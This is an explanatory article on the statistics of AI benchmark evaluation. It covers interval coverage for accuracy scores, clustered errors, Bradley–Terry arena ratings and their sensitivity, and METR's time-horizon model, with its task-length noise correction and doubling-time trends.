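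None of these intervals has at least 95% coverage at every true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 99.5%, both the Wilson and the Bayesian interval miss it whenever the AI model gets a question wrong, and coverage falls to 86%. At 99.95%, the Bayesian interval never contains the true accuracy, because even a perfect score gives an interval that ends at 99.92%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every accuracy, but it is wider, and its coverage is 99.2% in the example at 90% accuracy. For a benchmark that the best AI models have almost saturated, that guarantee may be worth the extra width.

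### What simulations found on small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against normal intervals for small language-model benchmarks. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the whole process with five random seeds. Both normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

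Part of this can be derived without simulation. If all accuracies are equally likely, then all n + 1 possible scores on an n-question test are equally likely too, so an AI model gets everything right or everything wrong with probability 2/(n + 1). In either case the normal interval has zero width and misses any true accuracy other than exactly 0 or 1. With three questions, these two scores occur half the time, so average coverage cannot exceed 50%, and the exact figure is 49.6%.

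The Bayesian intervals matched their intended coverage at every size because the simulation drew true accuracies from the same uniform prior that the intervals assume. This guarantees average coverage of exactly 95% for any number of questions. It is another form of the inverse crime, so the tests in the appendix are more informative. There, Bowyer and colleagues drew accuracies from other distributions, including one centred near 83%, and also fixed them at 50%, 80% and 95%. With few questions, the mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and the problem faded as the number of questions grew.

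The advice to use Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single accuracy has held up. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated 2,000 datasets at each of 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%. Arawjo also drew small samples from large real benchmarks, using the full benchmark's score as the truth.

| Questions | Normal, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Normal, real results | Wilson, real results |
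|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The normal interval does better on the real results, probably because fewer of those scores are close to 0% or 100%. The ordinary bootstrap is no better, with simulated coverage of 79.7% at 30 questions. If an AI model answers everything correctly, every resample is also perfect, so the interval again has zero width.

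Exact calculation can also check the simulation. Averaged over Arawjo's 12 pass rates, the normal interval's true coverage at 30 questions is 81.3%, while the simulation gave 80.3%. The gap is about four times the simulation's Monte Carlo error, and a single borderline outcome could explain most of it. At a true rate of 30%, a score of 5 out of 30 gives an upper limit of 30.003%, so a tiny numerical difference in the program would make the interval exclude the true rate. For the Wilson interval, the exact average is 95.8%, in line with the table.

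The two papers recommend different methods for comparing AI models that answered the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the normal interval. The lowest coverage in any simulated setting was 91.7% for Bonett–Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and Bonett–Price runs about 80 times faster. However, the difference in coverage is small, and the Bayesian method detected real differences more often, in 24.4% of simulated comparisons against 20.4% for Bonett–Price.

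### Questions that come in groups

All the calculations so far assume independent questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an influential early guide from Anthropic, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which is in effect the sandwich formula with each group treated as one observation.

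Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's AI models on three benchmarks. The last column gives the coverage of the ordinary 95% interval if the clustered standard error is correct.

| Benchmark | What forms a group | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions on one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 48% |
| MGSM | One question in many languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 70% |
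| RACE-H | Questions on one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 92% |

DROP has 9,622 questions, but at this ratio they carry as much information as about 1,040 independent ones. A large benchmark can therefore have worse coverage than a small one, but a simulation check that generated independent answers would show 95% coverage for all three.

Miller also recommends comparing two AI models question by question, since both tend to fail on the same hard questions and the shared difficulty cancels out. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the numbers in it give a half.)

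Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that the clustered intervals still contained the true value too rarely in small samples. The distribution they chose implies a strong average correlation, about 0.6, between answers in the same group. Only a Bayesian model with the same group structure as the simulation had the right coverage. It kept that coverage when they changed the distribution of accuracies, but they did not change how the groups varied.

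*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) offers a simpler correction. Anglin simulated a text classifier with 90% accuracy on texts by different people, some of whom write texts that are easier to classify than others. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the design-effect formula implies that an interval treating all texts as independent would contain the true accuracy only about two-thirds of the time. An Agresti–Coull interval based on the effective number of texts contained it 93.0% of the time. This rose to 94.7% when Anglin also allowed for the small number of people, which amounts to using 2.09 standard errors instead of 1.96.

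Simulation is useful for accuracy scores when the questions fall into a modest number of unequal groups, because no exact formula covers that case. The analyst has to build the groups into the simulated data and choose how similar the answers within a group are. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fit models that estimate the difficulty of each question and divide the variance of the scores among its sources. Such estimates could supply realistic values for the simulation. But both the simulation and the clustered formula account only for known groups, so they will miss the dependence if ten questions rely on the same obscure fact and nobody has labelled them as related.

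### The Bradley–Terry model

A head-to-head rating replaces right answers with wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, each AI model i has one strength ξᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(ξⱼ − ξᵢ)).

If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(ξ) = −Σ wᵢⱼ ln(1 + exp(ξⱼ − ξᵢ)),

summed over all ordered pairs. Only differences matter, so the analyst fixes one strength, often at zero. Many leaderboards multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to put them on the Elo scale used in chess.

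With two AI models, a head-to-head rating is an accuracy score in different units. If A wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the estimated rating difference is ln(70/30) = 0.85, or 147 Elo points. Its standard error is 38 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 73 to 221.

The log-likelihood is concave in the strengths. If we move along any straight line, changing each ξᵢ at a rate vᵢ, the second derivative is

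−Σ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j and the sum runs over unordered pairs. No term can be positive. The total is zero only if vᵢ = vⱼ for every pair that met. If a chain of comparisons links all the AI models, this means changing every strength equally, which fixing one of them rules out. The function then has at most one peak, and starting the search at the true strengths does no harm once it converges. (Concavity depends on the scale. The same likelihood need not be concave in exp(ξᵢ), another common way of writing the strengths.)

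The likelihood has a finite peak only if, however we divide the AI models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A chain of comparisons linking all the models is not enough. If one group never lost to the other, raising all its strengths together would make its wins over the other group more probable and leave the probabilities of all other results unchanged, so the likelihood would keep rising without reaching a peak. When the condition holds, spreading the strengths apart without limit always makes some observed win nearly impossible, so the likelihood eventually falls.

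New and very strong AI models are the most likely to violate this condition. A model that wins 95% of its comparisons on average has a 21% chance of winning all of its first 30, and it would then have no finite maximum-likelihood rating. The fitting program will usually output a number anyway, but that number depends on the program's stopping rule or on a penalty.

*GraphForge* (2026), which rates AI agents on work tasks, kept Claude Opus 4.8 in the fit as a "bridge node" to connect the comparisons but left it out of the main table. Its intervals come from resampling the outcomes for each pair 10,000 times. If one side won every comparison in a pair, every resample repeats that result, just as bootstrapping a perfect test score always gives a perfect score.

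*SWE-Duel* (2026), an arena for coding agents, shows how uncertain the rankings from a small tournament can be. On its strength scale, the 95% interval for the top entry, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, runs from +1.30 to +9.48, and the data are compatible with any rank from first to fifth. No two neighbours in the ranking of 11 can be distinguished. Two of the weaker entries have exactly the same lower limit, −12.57, possibly because the fitting program stops there on resamples where the likelihood has no finite maximum. If so, the limit reflects the program more than the agents. A simulation check could count how often the likelihood has no finite maximum for a given schedule of matches, which can't be learned from concavity or large-sample theory.

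### How Chatbot Arena checked its intervals

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Chatbot Arena*) turn these votes into ratings by weighting them so that every pair of models counts equally, then maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood. They compute sandwich confidence intervals for the ratings.

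They checked coverage by simulation, drawing the strengths from a beta distribution, generating votes from the Bradley–Terry model, and computing the intervals in 20 trials for each setting. Coverage centred on the intended level regardless of the number of AI models. In a second simulation, the bootstrap and sandwich intervals performed almost identically.

This suggests that the program works correctly, but it is weak evidence about coverage. With 20 trials, the coverage estimate for any single AI model has a Monte Carlo error of about 5 percentage points. Averaging over the AI models reduces this error, but by less than it would if the ratings were independent, because all the ratings in a trial come from the same votes.

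The simulated strengths were also close together. They were drawn from a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, so no simulated AI model could beat another more than 73% of the time. In a sample of real votes from the same paper, GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13b 81% of the time. Chiang and colleagues say that other strengths gave similar results, but they give no details. Problems are most likely when the gaps in strength are large, because upsets become rare and the estimates less bell-shaped.

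Finally, the simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The sandwich interval is used because real votes may not, and the simulation did not test how well the interval protects against that.

### Two votes and the top rank

Small changes in the data can affect rankings far more than ratings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes (0.003% of the total) from a Chatbot Arena dataset changed the top-ranked AI model from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker opponent.

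Upsets matter most because a vote affects a rating in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If an AI model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss lowers its rating with a weight of 0.95, while a win raises it with a weight of only 0.05. Even so, two votes cannot change a rating much. For an AI model with 8,000 votes, roughly the Arena average in early 2024, each vote might carry about 0.2 units of information, for a total of 1,600. Dropping two losses this unexpected raises the model's estimated strength by about 2 × 0.95/1,600 = 0.0012, or 0.2 Elo points, compared with a standard error of about 4.3 points.

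If two votes can change the leader, the top two models were effectively tied, and properly computed intervals would have shown that. The result is a good argument against publishing ranks without intervals, but it isn't evidence that the intervals are too narrow. A simulation check can also tell leaderboard readers how often the best AI model comes first. With a true lead of 0.2 points and these standard errors, the best model would finish ahead of the second-best in about 51% of simulated datasets.

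Selective submission makes intervals misleading. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally strong versions of an AI model and publishes only the highest rating. If the ten errors are independent, the published rating is too high by 1.5 standard errors on average, and its 95% interval contains the true strength only 78% of the time. An ordinary simulation check would still show 95% coverage, because it simulates one submission and always keeps it. The simulation would have to include the private tests and the selection of the best result to reveal the problem, and outsiders may not know how many tests the developer ran.

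### One strength, and whose votes

The Bradley–Terry model gives every AI model a single strength, regardless of the question or the voter. Data from Chiang and colleagues show that strength varies with both.

In one comparison of GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, another AI model judged their responses to 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python (Wilson interval 83% to 99%) but 53.3% of those on film recommendations (36% to 70%). The two intervals do not overlap. GPT-4's lead is equivalent to about 585 Elo points on the first topic and 23 on the second, so the overall rating depends on what users ask.

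A model's rating also depends on who votes. Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge a sample of the Arena's battles. Users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b in 81% of them, and two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%. These rates imply a gap of about 254 Elo points for users and 330 to 370 for the experts. If the mix of voters changes, the ratings will change too, even if the models stay the same. Votes by the same person may also be correlated. The average user cast fewer than three votes, so this probably matters little unless a few people cast a large share.

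Even with fixed topics and voters, a single strength for each competitor can fail to predict win rates. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted strengths are all the same, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A simulation from those strengths would recover them with good coverage, even though every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points. The analyst could find this error without a simulation by comparing each pair's predicted and observed win rates.

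## Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses the abilities of AI systems in terms of human work. A time horizon also comes from a likelihood with a single peak, so the numerical search is rarely the problem. The difficulty is turning the fitted curve into hours. By early 2026 the strongest AI models had nearly saturated METR's tasks, and their horizons depended on modelling choices that had made little difference for earlier models.

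### METR's model

For an AI model with a 50% horizon of h and a slope of β, the probability of success at a task that takes a human expert time t is

p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

At t = h the probability is one half, and each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. METR chooses h and β for each AI model separately, by maximising

Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

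over the tasks. S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, and the weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Setting p(t) = 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR reported a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which together imply a slope of 0.6. With that slope, the predicted success rate is 91% on 15-minute tasks, 56% on 8-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides no data on the lower part of the curve, where the predicted success rate is close to zero.

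METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refitting the curve to each resample. METR said in January 2026 that these intervals had historically extended to about a factor of two on either side of the estimate. The interval Cotra cites for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it.

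### A single peak, and a ratio

Let a = β log h. The log-odds of success are then a − β log t, which is linear in a and β. If we change a at rate u and β at rate v, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is

−Σ w p(1 − p)(u − v log t)².

No term can be positive, and the sum is zero only if u = v log t for every task. If the suite contains two different task lengths, this requires u and v to both be zero. The log-likelihood is therefore strictly concave in (a, β), and a search that converges reaches the same estimate from any starting point.

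The likelihood has a finite peak unless some task length perfectly separates successes from failures. Suppose an AI model succeeds at every task up to 2 hours and fails at every task of 4 hours or more. The likelihood then keeps rising as the slope grows, and any horizon between 2 and 4 hours fits equally well. An AI model that succeeds at every task has no finite horizon. Perfect separation hardly ever occurs on the full suite, because AI models fail some easy tasks and complete some hard ones.

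The guarantee applies to a and β, not to h. At a slope of zero, the curve predicts 50% for every task whatever h is, so the likelihood is flat in h. A program that searches over h directly could stall there if it starts near zero slope. In a simulation check, starting the program at the true parameters would hide this problem.

Even a perfect fit can give an unstable horizon, because log h is the ratio a/β. Suppose the data show that an AI model completes 74% of 2-hour tasks but leave the slope uncertain. Slopes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 then imply horizons of about 6, 11 and 65 hours. Equal changes in the slope produce very unequal changes in the horizon, which is probably why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further upward than downward.

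### Would 1,000 replicates have exposed the penalty?

Until March 2026, METR's program penalised steep slopes, and correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. The calculation below uses METR's published numbers, not an actual study, to assess whether a simulation check would have exposed the mistake.

At most, the penalised horizon was 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the corrected one, a difference of 0.22 in the natural logarithm. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 2.52 log units. If the log horizon is roughly normal, its spread is 2.52/3.92 = 0.64, and the Monte Carlo error of its average over 1,000 replicates is

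0.64 / √1000 = 0.02.

The bias would be about 11 Monte Carlo standard errors, and still 3.5 with only 100 replicates. The spread of 0.64 also includes variation from the choice of tasks, so keeping the tasks fixed in the simulation would reduce the noise and make the bias easier to detect.

This calculation assumes that the penalty distorts the fit to simulated data about as much as the fit to real data. It should, because the distortion depends on the slope and on the curvature of the log-likelihood. In logistic regression, that curvature depends on the task lengths and the fitted probabilities, and which attempts succeeded affects it only through those probabilities.

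The analyst would still have to find the cause of the bias. A correct program would probably also overestimate the log horizon on average, because the horizon's distribution is skewed upward, so the analyst could attribute the whole bias to skew. The slopes would distinguish the two explanations, because the penalty and the usual small-sample bias shift them in opposite directions. A quicker test is to fit the same simulated datasets with a standard logistic regression routine and the same weights. Two correct programs should agree to several decimal places on every dataset, so a handful of datasets would be enough.

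Checking coverage would have been an unreliable way to detect an upward bias of 0.22 log units. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.64, a 95% interval of the right width with that bias still covers the true value 93.6% of the time. A study with 1,000 replicates would find that significantly below 95% only about half the time.

METR's bootstrap could hide even this loss. Family averages already contain the random variation of tasks and attempts, and resampling tasks and attempts inside each family adds that variation again. For a plain average over 79 families of three tasks, with eight independent attempts per task, the bootstrap variance is too large by a factor of

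(1 − 1/79) + (1 − 1/3) + (1 − 1/8) = 2.5.

The resulting interval would contain the true value 99.8% of the time. If all the variation lay between tasks instead of attempts, coverage would be 98.8%, and if it all lay between families, about 95%. The same double counting should make a horizon's intervals too wide on data with independent attempts, although a horizon is not a plain average. Measuring the effect exactly would take a lot of computation, because reproducing METR's pipeline once requires about 300,000 logistic fits.

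The result of the check also depends on which AI model supplies the generating parameters. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models, lowered those of weak ones, and hardly changed those in between. To see why, note that it does not apply to a, so at the peak the predicted and observed numbers of successes still agree:

Σ w (S − p) = 0.

If a shallower curve predicts fewer successes on short tasks, it must predict more on long ones. It pivots around the task lengths where the data are most informative. For a strong AI model, the 50% point is at a longer task length than the pivot, so a shallower curve moves it to an even longer one. If the pivot is at 2 hours, a slope that is 11% too shallow raises a 12-hour horizon by about a quarter.

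An analyst who ran the check only on a mid-range AI model could therefore have found almost no bias in the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would have been a better test, because it falls when the curve flattens even if the 50% horizon stays the same. With a slope of 0.6, flattening the curve by 11% lowers the 80% horizon by 25%.

### Curves, easy tasks and public tasks

The check would not test whether success follows a logistic curve. METR refitted the results of Opus 4.6 with eleven alternative methods. One capped the probability of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another used a Cauchy curve, which approaches certainty much more slowly, and a third averaged the success rates of tasks within a factor of two in length. Estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered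 the 50% horizon, by up to 35% for recent AI models.

Much of the disagreement comes from easy tasks. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on a task, a single failure lowers the log-likelihood by ln 1000 = 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted 50% chance of success. Such failures therefore make the fitted slope shallower, which for a strong AI model means a longer 50% horizon.

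This is why the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR counted its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, so the implied slope rose from 0.6 to at least 0.9. A measure of capability should not fall when performance improves, so this is a defect of the curve and not only a source of uncertainty. The effect was substantial only for Opus 4.6, the AI model closest to the upper end of the task suite.

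The choice of tasks mattered even more. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and dropping them reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change was within 5 to 10%.

Almost all of the difference comes from research tasks in a set called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of attempts, up from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for the previous version, Opus 4.5. These tasks involve optimising a program or a training run, which Opus 4.6 does unusually well. Leaked answers are another possible explanation, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the research tasks among them. METR's explanation, that a few long tasks can move the estimate a great deal, seems right. A simulation that keeps the tasks fixed misses this kind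 of uncertainty, which the bootstrap accounts for.

Simulated attempts would also give less consistent results than real ones. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's horizon is in this range, so the fitted curve puts its chance of success near 50%. If it made six independent attempts at each task with that probability, only 3% of tasks would give six identical results, but the real share is about two thirds. Across all AI models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found identical results in 83% of cases, whereas the fitted curves predict about 60%.

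### Noise in the human task times

METR's likelihood treats the length of every task as known. For tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, the length is the geometric mean of their times. For the others, it is an estimate by a researcher or an expert. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that are 8 hours or longer, people had completed only five under timed conditions.

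METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks, and compared estimates of task length with later timings. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. The corresponding standard deviations of the log length are 0.78 and 1.05.

Errors of this size favour strong AI models. If a task really takes 8 hours, there is a 19% chance that its estimated length exceeds 20 hours. In that case, an AI model that completes it gets credit for a task of more than 20 hours. Since few tasks in the suite really take longer, many of those with the longest estimates are probably overestimates like this.

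To measure the effect, METR used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The method adds further noise on purpose, observes how the result changes, and extrapolates backwards to no noise:

1. Choose a noise level λ. At λ = 1, the added noise has the same variance as the noise already present.
2. Multiply the task lengths by random factors with that variance, keep the real successes and failures, and refit the curve. METR did this 200 times at each level.
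3. Fit a trend to the results. METR assumed that the horizon at level λ is the observed horizon times exp(cλ), and estimated c.
4. Set λ = −1. Because variances add, this corresponds to removing the existing noise.

For Opus 4.6, the correction reduces the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies c = 0.45, so adding as much noise again would raise the horizon by 56% on average. But the effect varied between the noisy datasets, and at roughly that noise level, 95% of them raised the horizon by between zero and 150%. Reversing those changes gives reductions between zero and 60%, the same range that METR could not rule out.

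The table shows METR's corrected 50% horizons for Opus 4.6, in hours. The uncorrected values follow from the percentages that METR reported.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

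The corrected horizons agree much better across curves than the uncorrected ones, which is some evidence that noise in the task lengths caused part of the disagreement. On private tasks, three of the four corrected horizons lie at or just below 5.3 hours, the lower end of the published interval, although each choice that produced them is defensible.

SIMEX extrapolates to noise levels below that of the original data, where the trend cannot be observed. It also failed for one flexible curve, which sometimes never crossed 50% after METR added noise. METR's other test, which caps all task lengths at 8 hours, needs no extrapolation. The cap lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths cannot account for the long horizons.

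The task times may contain systematic errors as well as random noise. The geometric means leave out people who tried a task and failed, and these people might have needed longer than those who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, whereas the SIMEX correction lowered them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. A simulation check that treats the recorded task times as true would miss all of these errors.

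### Why a common slope predicts better

METR compared the curves by refitting them without one AI model's attempts on one family of tasks, predicting those attempts, and repeating this for every AI model and family. It first tried pulling each AI model's slope toward the average, and the predictions kept improving the harder it pulled. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models gave the best predictions.

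The original penalty also pulled the slopes, but toward zero, and there was no good reason to expect slopes near zero.

A common slope helps when the AI models' true slopes differ by less than the error in measuring them. Suppose the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. An AI model's own estimate then has a typical error of 0.2, while using the average slope instead reduces this to about 0.1, if enough AI models contribute to the average.

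A simulation check could easily have led the analyst to choose the worse method here. The estimated slopes in this example have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, because measurement error adds to the real differences. If the analyst used these estimates as generating parameters, the simulated AI models would differ more than twice as much as the real ones. The common slope would then have a typical error of 0.22, against 0.2 for separate slopes, so separate slopes would wrongly appear more accurate.

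With the common slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. These horizons imply a slope of 0.84 instead of 0.6. The SIMEX correction then lowers the 50% horizon by only 6%. Noise in the lengths of one AI model's hardest tasks cannot flatten its curve much when all AI models share the slope.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the data differently, into five groups of families, and reached the same conclusion. The common slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. They then replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible rising curve, also common to all AI models, and improved on all 12. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Advancing from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than advancing from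 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This matters most for AI models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the improvement does little to reduce the uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

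Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so "80% success at one-hour tasks" can mean two things. The typical horizon uses the success rate on a one-hour task of average difficulty, and the marginal horizon uses the success rate on a randomly chosen one-hour task.

Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy, with a 98% success rate, and half are hard, with a 50% success rate. A typical one-hour task, halfway between them on the log-odds scale, has a success rate of 87.5%, which is above the 80% threshold, but the average success rate across one-hour tasks is 74%, which is below it. At a 50% threshold, defining the horizon by the typical task or by the average success rate gives the same result if difficulties are symmetric around their average, because the effects of the harder and easier tasks cancel out.

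A February 2026 Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data found a large gap between the typical and marginal horizons. One standard deviation of unexplained difficulty made a task as hard as one 4.7 times as long. For Claude Opus 4.5, the typical 80% horizon was around 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes. METR's published figure was 42 minutes. The reanalysis initially described that figure as roughly the typical horizon, and argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice.

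METR's researchers agreed that the marginal horizon is the right target but said their method was already closer to it. Their curve has no term for the difficulty of individual tasks. It is fitted to all attempts at tasks of a given length together, so variation in difficulty makes the slope shallower and lowers the 80% horizon. This reply is persuasive. Nguyen and Fithian also define the success curve as the average success rate over tasks of a given length, which is the marginal definition. But a logistic curve can only approximate that average, and its 80% point may be wrong if its shape is wrong.

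The reason for the much shorter marginal horizon in the reanalysis is less certain. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, also with a marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. The two models' results probably differ because the reanalysis used one figure for the spread of difficulty across all tasks, including those with estimated human times, so errors in the estimates count as differences in difficulty. The statistician's model treated timed tasks and tasks with estimated times separately, and defined the horizon on timed tasks only.

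At higher success rates, the horizon depends even more on the curve. The formula gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds with the slope and horizon METR fitted to Opus 4.6, and about 2 minutes with the common slope. METR does not report such horizons and estimates that measuring them would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of tasks were broken, every AI model would fail them and have a 99% horizon of zero.

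### From horizons to a doubling time

METR measures the pace of progress by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The doubling time is the time over which this line rises by log 2. Errors in the horizons change the doubling time only if they vary with release date, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

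In a hypothetical series of 11 AI models released at equal intervals over three years, the time horizon doubles every 131 days. If only the last horizon needed correcting, and we lowered it by 36% as SIMEX did for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would lengthen only to 136 days. If the required correction instead grew steadily from zero for the first model to 36% for the last, the doubling time would be 142 days.

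ErnestScribbler also found the doubling time robust in METR's data, where it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and there isn't enough data to check whether this happened. The recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the estimated horizons of recent AI models would be too low.

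Changing the tasks had a larger effect. METR compared the trends for AI models released since 2023:

| | Earlier suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2023 (days) | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 (days) | 109 | 89 |
| Horizon of GPT-5 (minutes) | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
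| Horizon of GPT-4, March 2023 version (minutes) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The new suite raised the horizons of recent AI models and lowered those of old ones. Whether this shift is an error or a correction, it changes the slope of the trend. The two sets of AI models also differ slightly. The new doubling time lies inside the old interval, but this agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

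Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in a forecast. Over two years, a doubling time of 161 days multiplies the horizon by 23, and one of 107 days multiplies it by 113. Both doubling times are within METR's interval, so the forecast is this uncertain even if growth stays exponential.

The February reanalysis also tested that assumption. It fitted four curves for ability against release date: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. The four had nearly the same scores for predicting held-out data and nearly the same calibration, but their forecasts differ. The quadratic and the power law imply that growth in the horizon speeds up, while the levelling curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month.

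METR's researchers objected that the analysis used only recent AI models, although data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the older results badly. A refit with all the available data left the four curves about as close as before. In 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than either a straight line in the horizon itself or a hyperbola. This rules out growth by a fixed number of minutes per year, but leaves open whether exponential growth will continue, speed up or level off.

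A simulation from the exponential curve would recover the doubling time but would not reveal the other three possibilities. The analyst would have to simulate from each of the four curves and count how often the comparison selects the one that generated the data. The simulated AI models should also attempt the same tasks, because a task family that is unusually hard for one AI model is often hard for the others. These shared errors make differences between AI models more certain than the individual horizons, and METR considers its error bars for comparisons somewhat smaller.

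### METR's measurements since March 2026

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In a November update, Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements with a new task suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

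In March, METR hoped to use simulations and Bayesian models to study noise in the task lengths. The November update includes appendices on estimating task difficulty and on diagnostics for time horizons. This noise is a more pressing problem now because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. On the old suite, METR could work out how noisy its estimates were by comparing them with timings of the same tasks. Such comparisons are expensive for week-long tasks. An error that grows with task length would bias the doubling time as well as the horizons.

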